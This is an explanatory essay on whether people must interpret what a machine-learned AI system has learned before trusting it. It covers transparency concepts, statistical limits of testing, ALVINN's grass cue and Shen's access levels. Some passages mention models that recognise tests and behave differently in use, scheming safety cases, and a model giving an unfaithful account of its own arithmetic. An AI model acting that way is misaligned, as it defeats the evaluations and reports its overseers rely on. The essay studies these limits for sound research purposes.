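# Must we be able to interpret what a general AI system has learned in order to trust it?

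## Learned procedures and what it means to interpret them

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use are built using machine learning. Engineers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the computer does a task well. The adjusted numbers amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs or actions. No person wrote this procedure, and in most cases nobody can say in any detail how it works. Beisbart (2026) notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such systems produce a certain output for a given input.

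This matters more as systems become more general, meaning able to do or learn many different tasks. People give general systems work in which mistakes are serious, and many researchers, philosophers and regulators hold that nobody should do so until humans can explain what the system has learned. Opponents answer that people rely on many things they cannot explain, including other people, and that good evidence of how a system behaves is enough. Those who accept some version of the demand disagree about whether it applies to every part of a system, to the system as a whole, or only to the parts on which its safety depends.

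### The training algorithm and the learned procedure

In machine learning, "algorithm" can mean either the training algorithm, which engineers write, or the learned procedure that training produces. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that the creators of older, rule-based software fully determine its predictions, whereas in machine learning they specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions.

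Suppose an airport wants a warning when two aircraft on the same approach are getting too close. A programmer could write a rule by hand that gives a warning if the gap is under five miles and the aircraft behind is faster. Anyone who reads the rule knows what it will do for every pair of aircraft, including pairs that have never flown, and can change the threshold from five miles to four.

A neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, could do the same job. A small one might have two inputs (the gap and the difference in speed), two layers of 16 units each, and one output. Each unit in the layers multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output unit also computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and a result above zero means "warn". The network has 337 adjustable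 weights and constants: 48 in the first layer, 272 in the second and 17 at the output.

Training starts from random values. The training algorithm feeds in a recorded pair of aircraft along with the right answer, measures the error *L*, and shifts every adjustable number *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and *η* sets the size of the step. The algorithm then moves to the next pair and repeats this many thousands of times.

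Suppose the trained network gives the same answer as the handwritten rule for every pair of aircraft. The engineers have the full training algorithm, but they can learn almost nothing about the warnings by studying it, because nearly the same algorithm, given other examples, would have produced a network for reading X-rays. They can also print all 337 numbers in the network. But none of those numbers is the five-mile limit, which exists only as the combined effect of many weights, so nobody can change it to four miles by editing one number.

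Networks in practical use have millions or billions of such numbers. Beisbart and Räz explain that having them does not help much, because the units interact in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the activity inside the network to features they recognise in the data. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook therefore distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training, such as the number of layers, from the structure that emerges during training, which is the only part in dispute.

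A learned procedure can also solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside Claude, the company's language model (a network trained on text to predict the next word), as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Nobody had programmed that method. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

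### A model and the system around it

A trained network of this kind is a model, which takes no action by itself. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter, in which the model outputs its confidence that a message is spam and a separate decision rule discards the message if that confidence exceeds a threshold. The system is the whole that acts, made up of models, tools, memory, rules and the connections between them. A component is any part of the system with its own inputs and outputs.

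Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, give a fuller example from air traffic control. They studied what an AI system would need to assist with arrival control, which means keeping incoming aircraft flowing efficiently while maintaining a minimum separation between them. They chose this task because controllers tolerate no major errors and are reluctant to change a workflow they have spent a century refining. Rules can also change from one day to the next, so a fixed program would need constant rewriting. They therefore imagine a system that learns, works beside a human controller, and gradually takes over subtasks, any of which the controller can switch off. Such a system might later expand into related services: detecting conflicts between flight paths, planning routes, handing aircraft over to neighbouring zones, and answering pilots' requests.

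Their paper sets out what the system must be able to do and leaves its make-up open. One plausible design has these components:

- an arrival-time predictor, a neural network trained on past flights, which estimates when each aircraft will reach the runway
- a sequence planner, another trained network, which proposes a landing order and the speeds and headings to achieve it
- a language model, which turns the day's directives and the pilots' requests into settings for the planner and can write out reasons for a plan
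- a separation checker, a short handwritten program that tests each plan against the minimum distance and blocks any plan that breaks it
- a memory of traffic, plans and the controller's corrections, from which the trained components go on learning
- a display on which the controller accepts, alters or rejects each plan and switches subtasks on and off

The predictor, the planner and the language model run on learned procedures, and a competent programmer could read the rest of the system. But safety also depends on how the parts are connected. If the checker works from radar positions and projects them forward by simple physics, a bad estimate from the predictor wastes time and fuel. If the checker instead takes its positions from the predictor, the same bad estimate can let two aircraft come too close, even though a programmer can read every line of the checker.

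### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a learned procedure produces its behaviour. An explanation is a statement of why a system behaves or behaved in a certain way, in terms its audience understands. The planner's interpretability depends on the planner and on who is studying it. A person or a machine produces an explanation of this morning's landing order, and that explanation can be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the procedure computes. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was clear but had low faithfulness.

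A procedure is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings even with full access to its code and numbers, so it can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Kästner and Crook add that relevance depends on what the person wants to find out. For example, an engineer tracing a fault in the planner needs details that a controller deciding whether to accept a plan does not.

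Secrecy is a different obstacle from opacity. If a supplier refuses to publish a ten-line rule, the public can't see it, although anyone who saw it could follow it. Publishing every weight of a large network removes the secrecy but leaves the network just as opaque. For the purposes of oversight, a system is transparent when overseers can get the information they need about it, which may concern its internals, its structure or its conduct. A log of every plan that the checker blocked would make the arrival system more transparent, but it wouldn't make the planner more interpretable.

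Still, writers use "transparency" loosely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching resource, combines two dictionary meanings, being able to see through an object and being open to inspection, into one principle that includes interpretability. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "transparent" and "opaque" sometimes describe AI systems and sometimes describe people's knowledge of them.

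"Interpretability" and "explainability" are used even less consistently. Beisbart and Räz discuss them together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on how to divide them. Some authors who do divide them define them in nearly opposite ways. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses "explainability" for explanation to ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. He uses "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanation to theorists, which is often technical, and also allows a broad sense that covers both. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the technical account the explanation and the plain meaning the interpretation. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the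 explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published his report, makes the same distinction in its risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, where explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why" it did and what the decision means for the user.

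Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, offer another pair of definitions, for use in physics. They tie interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content, so a model is explainable once someone can connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the field. They also class commercial language models as uninterpretable because users have no access to them, which confuses secrecy with opacity. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which combined a literature review with interviews in industry and academia, found no consensus on the terms, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still calls the terminology inconsistent. So when a law or a paper demands that AI be "interpretable", the word alone does not settle whether the demand concerns the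 mechanism or a reason that a user can understand.

### Lipton's three senses of a transparent model

Lipton uses "transparency" more narrowly, for understanding the mechanism by which a model works, and he finds three separate ideas in the literature.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once. More concretely, the person must be able to take the inputs and the learned numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The five-mile rule easily meets this standard. The 337-number network is a borderline case, since one prediction takes 304 multiplications, which a patient person with a calculator could finish in an afternoon. A large language model requires far too many calculations for a person to work through.

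A model is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, number and calculation) has a meaning that someone can put into words. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, each branching point might have a plain description such as "the gap is under five miles". The small network is not decomposable, because someone who had done all 304 multiplications would still not know what the seventh unit of the second layer stood for.

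A model can also be too large to understand as a whole even when each of its parts is meaningful. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Every question is clear, and any single case needs only 20 answers, but nobody can survey the full tree. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also thinks we shouldn't automatically believe intuitive meanings. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

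Lipton's remaining sense of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Modern neural networks have no comparable guarantee, so engineers who wrote every line of a training program may still be unable to predict whether it will work on a new problem. If they could prove that it would, the proof still would not show what the resulting procedure does.

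The first two senses distinguish the whole from its components, and the same distinction applies to a system whose components are themselves models. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a chain of models that rates the credibility of news websites. According to the paper, the system may not be fully interpretable at the level of its learned numbers, but its architecture offers insight because each intermediate module justifies its classification and the last step is a readable decision tree. The paper doesn't examine how good those justifications are. An overseer can therefore follow how the final verdict depends on the intermediate ones without knowing whether the reasons given for the intermediate ones are sound.

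### Studying behaviour and studying mechanism

Chalmers divides interpretability by the evidence it draws on. Behavioural interpretability analyses the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability analyses the internal processes that connect them. A behavioural study of the sequence planner might feed it thousands of invented traffic situations and chart how the landing order changes with the wind. A mechanistic study would record the activity of its units and try to work out which patterns stand for wind, spacing or a closed runway, and how the network uses them.

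Chalmers also subdivides the mechanistic kind, and one of his distinctions bears directly on safety. Finding that a concept is active inside a system is not enough to know what the system represents with it. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. Even a complete proposition might be a goal, a belief about the world or a supposition made for the sake of argument. In the planner, activity that stands for "runway closed" might represent a real closure or be part of a what-if calculation, and a controller would want to know which.

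People get explanations of AI systems in four main ways. They can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. They can fit a simpler explanation to an opaque model afterwards, such as a formula that imitates its outputs for cases close to the one in question. They can read a network's internal activations and alter them to see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, its answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. Or they can use the system's own stated reasoning, including its chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts.

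### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system they rely on. A system is trustworthy if it will do what people rely on it to do. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that neither entails the other, since people can trust an untrustworthy system and distrust a trustworthy one. They also argue that claims about trust are vague unless they specify the "contract", the particular behaviour that the user expects. The arrival system might be trustworthy for keeping aircraft apart but not for landing them in an efficient order. On their account, trust also requires risk, so a controller who would check every plan by hand anyway is not trusting the planner.

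Warranted trust is reliance based on good evidence of trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user whose confidence comes from a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but if someone secretly made the model worse, the user's confidence would not change. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how trustworthy it is, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

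Trust can therefore be unwarranted and still turn out well. A controller who relies on a sound planner because its display looks professional will come to no harm, but would have relied on an unsound one just as readily. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which need not be caused by the system's trustworthiness.

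Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands the system's real reasoning and finds that it matches good reasoning for the task, and extrinsic when it rests on the system's behaviour under evaluation. They compare a doctor who supports a diagnosis by citing respected studies with one who has a long record of correct diagnoses. An airport that approved the planner after a year of faultless trials would have extrinsic trust in it, which would be justified only to the extent that the trials resembled future traffic.

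## Why testing alone leaves a gap that explanation is meant to fill

The arrival system will meet weather, traffic and rules that a year of trials did not contain, and the main argument for requiring interpretability starts there:

1. A general system meets situations in which nobody has tested it.
2. Test results are evidence only about situations like those in the test.
3. A person who knows the procedure can predict what it will do in other situations.
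4. Overseers therefore need to know the procedure.

The handwritten five-mile rule shows why this argument is appealing. Anyone who has read the rule knows that a snowstorm won't change its warnings, because weather isn't one of its inputs. An overseer who has only a record of correct warnings can't rule out that snow would affect them unless the record covers snowy conditions.

### From Boden to Lenat and Marcus

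The philosopher Margaret Boden gave an early version of the argument in 1977. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes her comparison of AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them. Boden asked how to write programs that would keep control in human hands, and part of her answer was that they should be intelligible and explicit, with nothing important buried in procedures "whose aim and effect are obscure".

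Boden was thinking of programs that people write, but the safety engineers in the survey apply the same thought to learned procedures. Whitby wrote in 1996 that people can know that a neural network works, and can test it on a number of cases, but typically won't know exactly how it works. Nusser reported in 2009 that specialists in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that the networks will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Fox had written in 1993 that many branches of engineering have moved beyond purely empirical testing because they have strong theories of design, which let engineers predict how a thing will fail before they build it. For example, a structural engineer can calculate the load that will break a beam without breaking it.

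MIRI states the common view more mildly than Nusser does. It says that black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, can provide some confidence, and that people can check a system in more ways if they can inspect it.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make a stronger demand. They list sixteen capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences, beginning with explanation. The system should be able to recount the reasoning behind any answer and give the source of every item it used. If the user keeps asking "why?", the replies should lead to increasingly basic knowledge, ending in first principles or accepted facts. They acknowledge that people seldom hold each other to this standard but do expect it in science and in decisions such as a relative's medical care. The other fifteen include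 several kinds of reasoning, an accurate sense of what the system does not know, ethical principles that anyone affected can inspect, and sufficient speed.

### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians can say exactly how much a faultless record is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

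(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the same "rule of three". If none of 3,000 patients in a trial had a side effect, the drug might still cause it in one patient in 1,000.

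A busy airport might land 250,000 aircraft a year. A year without failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/250,000, or about one in 83,000 landings. At that rate the airport would average three failures a year, so a year without any is weaker evidence than it sounds. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about thirty million failure-free landings, or 120 years at this airport. In general, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states that showing a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free trials for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%.

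Whether testers can reach such numbers depends on the target. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* contrasts the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, with aircraft flight control, where the requirement may be one failure in a billion flight hours. About 3,000 demands without a failure would support the reactor's figure. For aircraft, Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the chance of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, a single copy of the system would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. *Design for Validation* concludes that engineers must add analysis to testing when the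 required reliability is this high.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. DeepMind had made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, claiming that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers replied that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure rates near one in a billion, and that no known method can show such rates by black-box testing alone. They also judged that eleven tests of the model's awareness of its own situation amounted to about three distinct ones. The 3/*n* formula assumes independent trials, so near-copies of a test add little evidence.

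The gap may not matter for less demanding targets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI regulation calls for, accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for well-defined properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias. It objects to using them to support claims that a dangerous property is absent, where a mistake would be very serious.

Testers can also use test results to estimate the risk of rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each test query will draw out a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries, and the paper extends this trend to forecast risk in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried a similar method on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 original queries.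 Estimates from a random 30% of the paraphrases reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. These methods weaken the claim that testing cannot account for rare failures. But randomly splitting one collection produces two similar sets of queries, and the 2025 paper varied only the number of queries, not their kind.

### When conditions change

A bound of 3/*n* applies only while the conditions of the test persist. Ladkin requires that future inputs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, that every past failure was noticed, and that no hidden factor was at work. He gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the operating record but occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will fail there, even if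 all the other inputs are the same.

This condition also applies to simulation. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could verify a one-in-a-billion rate in about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. An airport could run its planner through decades of simulated traffic in a few weeks. But the resulting bound would hold for real traffic only to the extent that the simulator matched it.

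Nobody can list in advance the differences that will matter for an AI system. Traditional engineers try to identify every hazard before a system starts work, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI because developers discover new capabilities and risks only when they test a system under conditions close to real use. It is therefore hard to dispute that general systems meet untested situations.

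*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for inferring safety from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in real use, and a pass must reflect a general safety property rather than skill at passing the test. Running more trials helps only with the first condition. A model that has learned a shallow rule can pass every test until conditions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that, until such a model fails, its outputs alone cannot distinguish it from one that has learned a sound procedure. The problem is worse with models that recognise when they are being tested.

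*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) turns this into a theorem about models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. If the condition is present in a fraction *ε* of test inputs, the chance that *m* random tests all miss it is (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. For example, when one test input in 10,000 meets the condition, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. The paper proves that no estimate of risk from such tests can guarantee an average error below a fixed multiple of (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. This is a worst-case result, which shows that the tests would fail for some possible models but not how often training produces one.

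### What arrival control requires

Bieger and Thórisson use the needs of air traffic control to argue that AI systems must be understood. Controllers tolerate no major errors, so an airport may refuse even a system that outperforms humans on average, because nobody can be sure it won't fail unpredictably.

They derive four groups of requirements, which they regard as necessary for a general AI but not sufficient:

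- **Ways of learning.** The system should learn from examples, from rewards, from unlabelled data and from a controller's teaching.
- **Cumulative learning.** It should go on learning while in use, sometimes from a single example, and build new skills on old ones without losing them.
- **Flexibility.** It should cope with unfamiliar conditions or at worst degrade gracefully, call a human when its confidence is low, and adapt when controllers announce a change such as a new minimum separation.
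- **Understandability.** Humans should be able to understand how it reaches its decisions.

Understandability has three parts. A system is legible if it expresses its learned procedures and decisions in a form people can easily read, such as rules or program code. It is traceable if people can follow its decision-making at a level that makes sense to them, even if they do not understand each small decision. It is verifiable if its functions are small enough for a person or a program to check.

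These requirements apply to different parts of the arrival system. The separation checker is the component most likely to be verifiable. Legibility rules out a neural network as the sequence planner, since the planner's learned procedure consists of weights, but traceability does not. A log might record that the predictor supplied certain arrival times, that the planner ordered the aircraft accordingly, and that the checker passed the plan. The controller could follow this even with two opaque components, and Bieger and Thórisson expressly allow for black-box decisions at the lowest level. Their paper lists the three properties side by side and does not discuss what to do with a system that is traceable but not legible.

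They then rate existing approaches by examining the designs, without running any system:

| Approach | What people can follow | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | Almost nothing: single units mean nothing to people | Engineers cannot adapt one part alone |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Almost nothing: the learned policy is a single block | Often has too many possible situations to cover |
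| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Which subtask ran, but not how it works | People usually have to specify the structure |
| Classifier systems, which evolve sets of rules | Fairly readable rules | Weak on sequences of actions with delayed rewards |
| Inductive programming, which infers programs from data | Readable programs | Cannot deal with unknown situations |
| Decision trees | The questions behind each answer | Little modularity or transfer between tasks |
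| NARS, a general reasoning system | Reasoning traces, which can grow too long to follow | Takes a graduate student about a year to learn |
| AERA, a general control system made of small causal models | Goals and decisions at any level of detail | Complex, thinly documented and hard to use |

Bieger and Thórisson find that only NARS and AERA, the two systems designed for general intelligence, meet the requirements or could with some adaptation. Their ratings are judgements about designs, and the paper reports no experiment in which an understandable system made fewer mistakes than an opaque one. Inductive programming produces readable programs but cannot handle unknown situations, so a readable procedure is not necessarily robust. The 2018 assessment of neural networks is also partly out of date, since many language models can now follow a changed rule stated in their instructions without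 retraining.

### The vehicle at the bridge

The best-known case of an explanation filling this gap comes from an early self-driving vehicle. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes training a network on two miles of a four-lane highway. The network then drove about four miles by itself, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

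The network had only four units between the image and the steering output, so Pomerleau could draw each unit's weights as a picture. Many of the large weights lay in the upper corners of the image, away from the lane markings. Throughout the training stretch, the upper left corner had shown a dark triangle of grass. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far right to steer. On the bridge, a barrier replaced the grass. In a separate test on 180 images, the network's steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail.

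Once Pomerleau knew that the network was relying on grass, he could see which remedies would fail. More driving data would not help, because bridges are rare. A network that relies on grass steers slightly better on most images and very badly on a few, so training that minimises the total error will favour that reliance. Adding random speckle to the images made the steering worse, because it hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass. He therefore inserted or recoloured whole shapes, mostly near the upper corners, in three out of every four training presentations. The retrained network steered about as well on guardrail images as on the rest. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before the road changed width and it had trouble again.

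In this case the explanation came after the failure, too late to warn anyone about the width of the road, but it led to a repair that no one could have worked out from a pass rate. Pomerleau argues that understanding a network can also reveal its weak points in advance. For example, he trained a network on a road with no left turns, and the picture of its weights showed nothing obviously wrong. He then fed it roads at many positions and angles and charted how strongly it activated the correct steering output. The chart showed at once that the network would fail on left turns.

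That chart was a well-planned test that required no access to the network's interior, an instance of what Chalmers calls behavioural interpretability. The 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* likewise reports that Pomerleau identified the grass cue by extensively testing the network's responses to visual stimuli, whereas the thesis relies mainly on the weights. Both accounts support the value of knowing which cue a system uses, but they give less support to the idea that overseers must examine the network's interior to find it.

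### Whether knowing the procedure closes the gap

An explanation of a learned procedure is a generalisation from evidence. The explanation that a network steers by the grass, for example, is based on some pictures of weights and some trials, and it could be wrong or incomplete for images that nobody examined. Pomerleau interpreted one unit in another network as a detector for the left edge of the road, but he was puzzled that it also had large weights from the far right of the image. Anyone who used his interpretation to predict that unit's behaviour would be assuming that those weights did not matter.

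A causal explanation still has an advantage over a pass rate, even one of 99%, because it suggests where to look for other failures. If the vehicle relies on roadside grass as its cue, it should also go wrong in tunnels and where snow covers the ground, and a few trials could confirm or refute that.

People can misjudge even software they wrote themselves. Ladkin describes a developer who assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The developer had deliberately avoided any such dependence, but when the assessors tested the program by switching on a signal jammer, it soon stopped working properly.

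Readable systems also become harder to predict as they grow. MIRI asks whether a system of 100,000 logical rules is still easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 100,000 nodes, which links named variables by probabilities. A user can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a given statement, which may not be possible with the rules.

Cyc, the logic-based system that Lenat's company built over four decades, is a real example on a larger scale. People wrote tens of millions of its rules and assertions by hand. It can give a complete trace of the reasoning behind each answer, so it comes much closer than a neural network to meeting the first requirement on Lenat and Marcus's list. But they estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Most of its rules are true only by default, so a long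 chain of sensible steps can still end in a false conclusion.

Cyc's makers also failed to foresee how one of its main parts would behave. Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, and it once had a general theorem prover to fall back on when those failed. In a footnote, Lenat reports that the team noticed "empirically" that the theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. When they turned it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc's traces can explain an answer after it has been given, but the argument from untested situations depends on someone being able to predict the answer beforehand.

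A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but Fox, in a passage that MIRI quotes, points out that it is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of actual use. A proof that the separation checker enforces its minimum distance would not help if the danger were a vehicle on the runway.

The weakest step of the argument is the last, from the limits of testing to a need for interpretability. If tests cannot settle the matter, overseers need something more, but knowledge of the procedure is only one candidate. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* lists interpretability alongside constraints on a system's architecture, guarantees from training, and monitoring during use. *Position*, despite its doubts about behavioural evidence, does not treat interpretability as a full replacement for it today. Given accurate positions, the arrival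 system's separation checker would still block an unsafe plan in weather that nobody had tested, without the controller needing to know why the planner had proposed it, though it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to write into it.

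## Whether trust requires understanding

Many researchers and regulators hold that trust in an AI system is justified only if someone can explain how the system works. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) collects statements of this view, including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that called opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step".

Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first and gradually come to trust the device. These examples count heavily against the claim that everyone who relies on a system must understand it. They are consistent with a more cautious claim, that somebody must understand the system, because the pacemaker's engineers can explain it and the patient relies on them. The sequence planner fails even this weaker requirement, because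 nobody can explain what it has learned.

### What anyone can learn by running a model

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen borrows the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and divides it into three parts: the inputs the system will meet, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for pass or fail. For the sequence planner, the inputs might be all of next year's traffic, the task might be to measure the smallest distance between any two aircraft under each plan, and the planner would fail if that distance ever fell below the minimum. The planner's trustworthiness is then a probability:

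P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls each piece of evidence a "behavior certificate", which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. The observation can come from running the model, from interpreting it, or from its design. For example, someone who knows that a network's structure ignores the order of its inputs can conclude, without running the network or interpreting its weights, that shuffling the inputs will never change the answer.

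Shen then ranks people's access to a model:

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How does it perform on any given task and data? |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its workings | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

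The argument that interpretability is unnecessary runs as follows:

1. To trust a system is to expect it to fulfil a contract.
2. Every contract concerns behaviour that someone could measure by running the system.
3. A person with level 2 access can run the system on any input and measure any such behaviour.
4. Level 2 access is therefore enough to judge whether the system will fulfil its contract.
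5. Only level 3 adds an understanding of the system's workings, so that understanding is unnecessary.

Shen presents the result as following directly from the definitions. But step 4 requires the right inputs and enough time to try them, as well as permission to run the model. The 337-number network that warns about aircraft has only two inputs. A tester could map its behaviour almost completely in about 200,000 runs by varying the gap from 0 to 50 miles in steps of 0.1 miles and the speed difference from −200 to 200 knots in steps of 1 knot. If the planner handles 20 aircraft, each in any of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁶⁰ possible situations. A tester can try only a tiny sample of them and doesn't know which ones will occur next winter.

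Shen accepts much of this. When testers have plenty of data from the conditions of use, they can estimate directly how well the model performs. Otherwise they must infer it from substitute data, which can take "enormous effort". Even with the right data, *n* tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*.

The argument also depends on a system behaving the same way in tests and in use. Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input, and counts any random numbers as part of the input. But the arrival system's trained components keep learning, so the planner that the airport tested in June is a different function by December. A model that recognises tests can also be deterministic and still behave differently in use, because some detail of the input differs between the two. The testers would have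 to reproduce real conditions down to that detail without knowing what it was.

Step 2 is also disputable, because some requirements, such as ethical ones, are hard to turn into a measurement. Shen thinks people should do the work of defining them, but also lists as a benefit of interpretability that someone who understands a model may see that it is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

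Testing can be enough to justify trust in a narrow, stable component with few inputs. It would also be enough for a general system if somebody could run unlimited trials on the right inputs. Nobody can, so interpretability can still provide useful evidence, though that doesn't make it a condition of trust.

### Whether an explanation would be enough

Understanding a system can be a reason to distrust it. Once Pomerleau knew that his network steered by the grass, he knew not to rely on it at bridges. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because spoons often appeared beside the sauce in its training pictures. Anyone who knows this can expect mistakes when either appears without the other. Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at producing this kind of negative evidence. One bad step in a model's reasoning is enough to predict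 failures, whereas dozens of findings that it has learned "the right things" do not establish that it will perform well.

Programmers have the same experience with human-written code. They may trust a short program after reading it, but they also test a long one. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about some programs can be answered only by running them. Shen concludes that on many real problems people need to run a model before they trust it. That leaves room for exceptions, since reading or proof alone might be enough to trust a component as simple as the separation checker.

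In medicine, explanations that seemed complete have turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because those who took it with a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't.

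These doctors could not tell whether their explanation was true until they ran the trials. A defender of the requirement could reply that the explanation was false, and that a true one would have been enough. But an overseer with a true explanation of a learned procedure still needs to know whether the procedure is safe. An engineer might know exactly how the planner spaces aircraft and still have to find out whether that spacing is safe in the turbulence behind a heavy jet.

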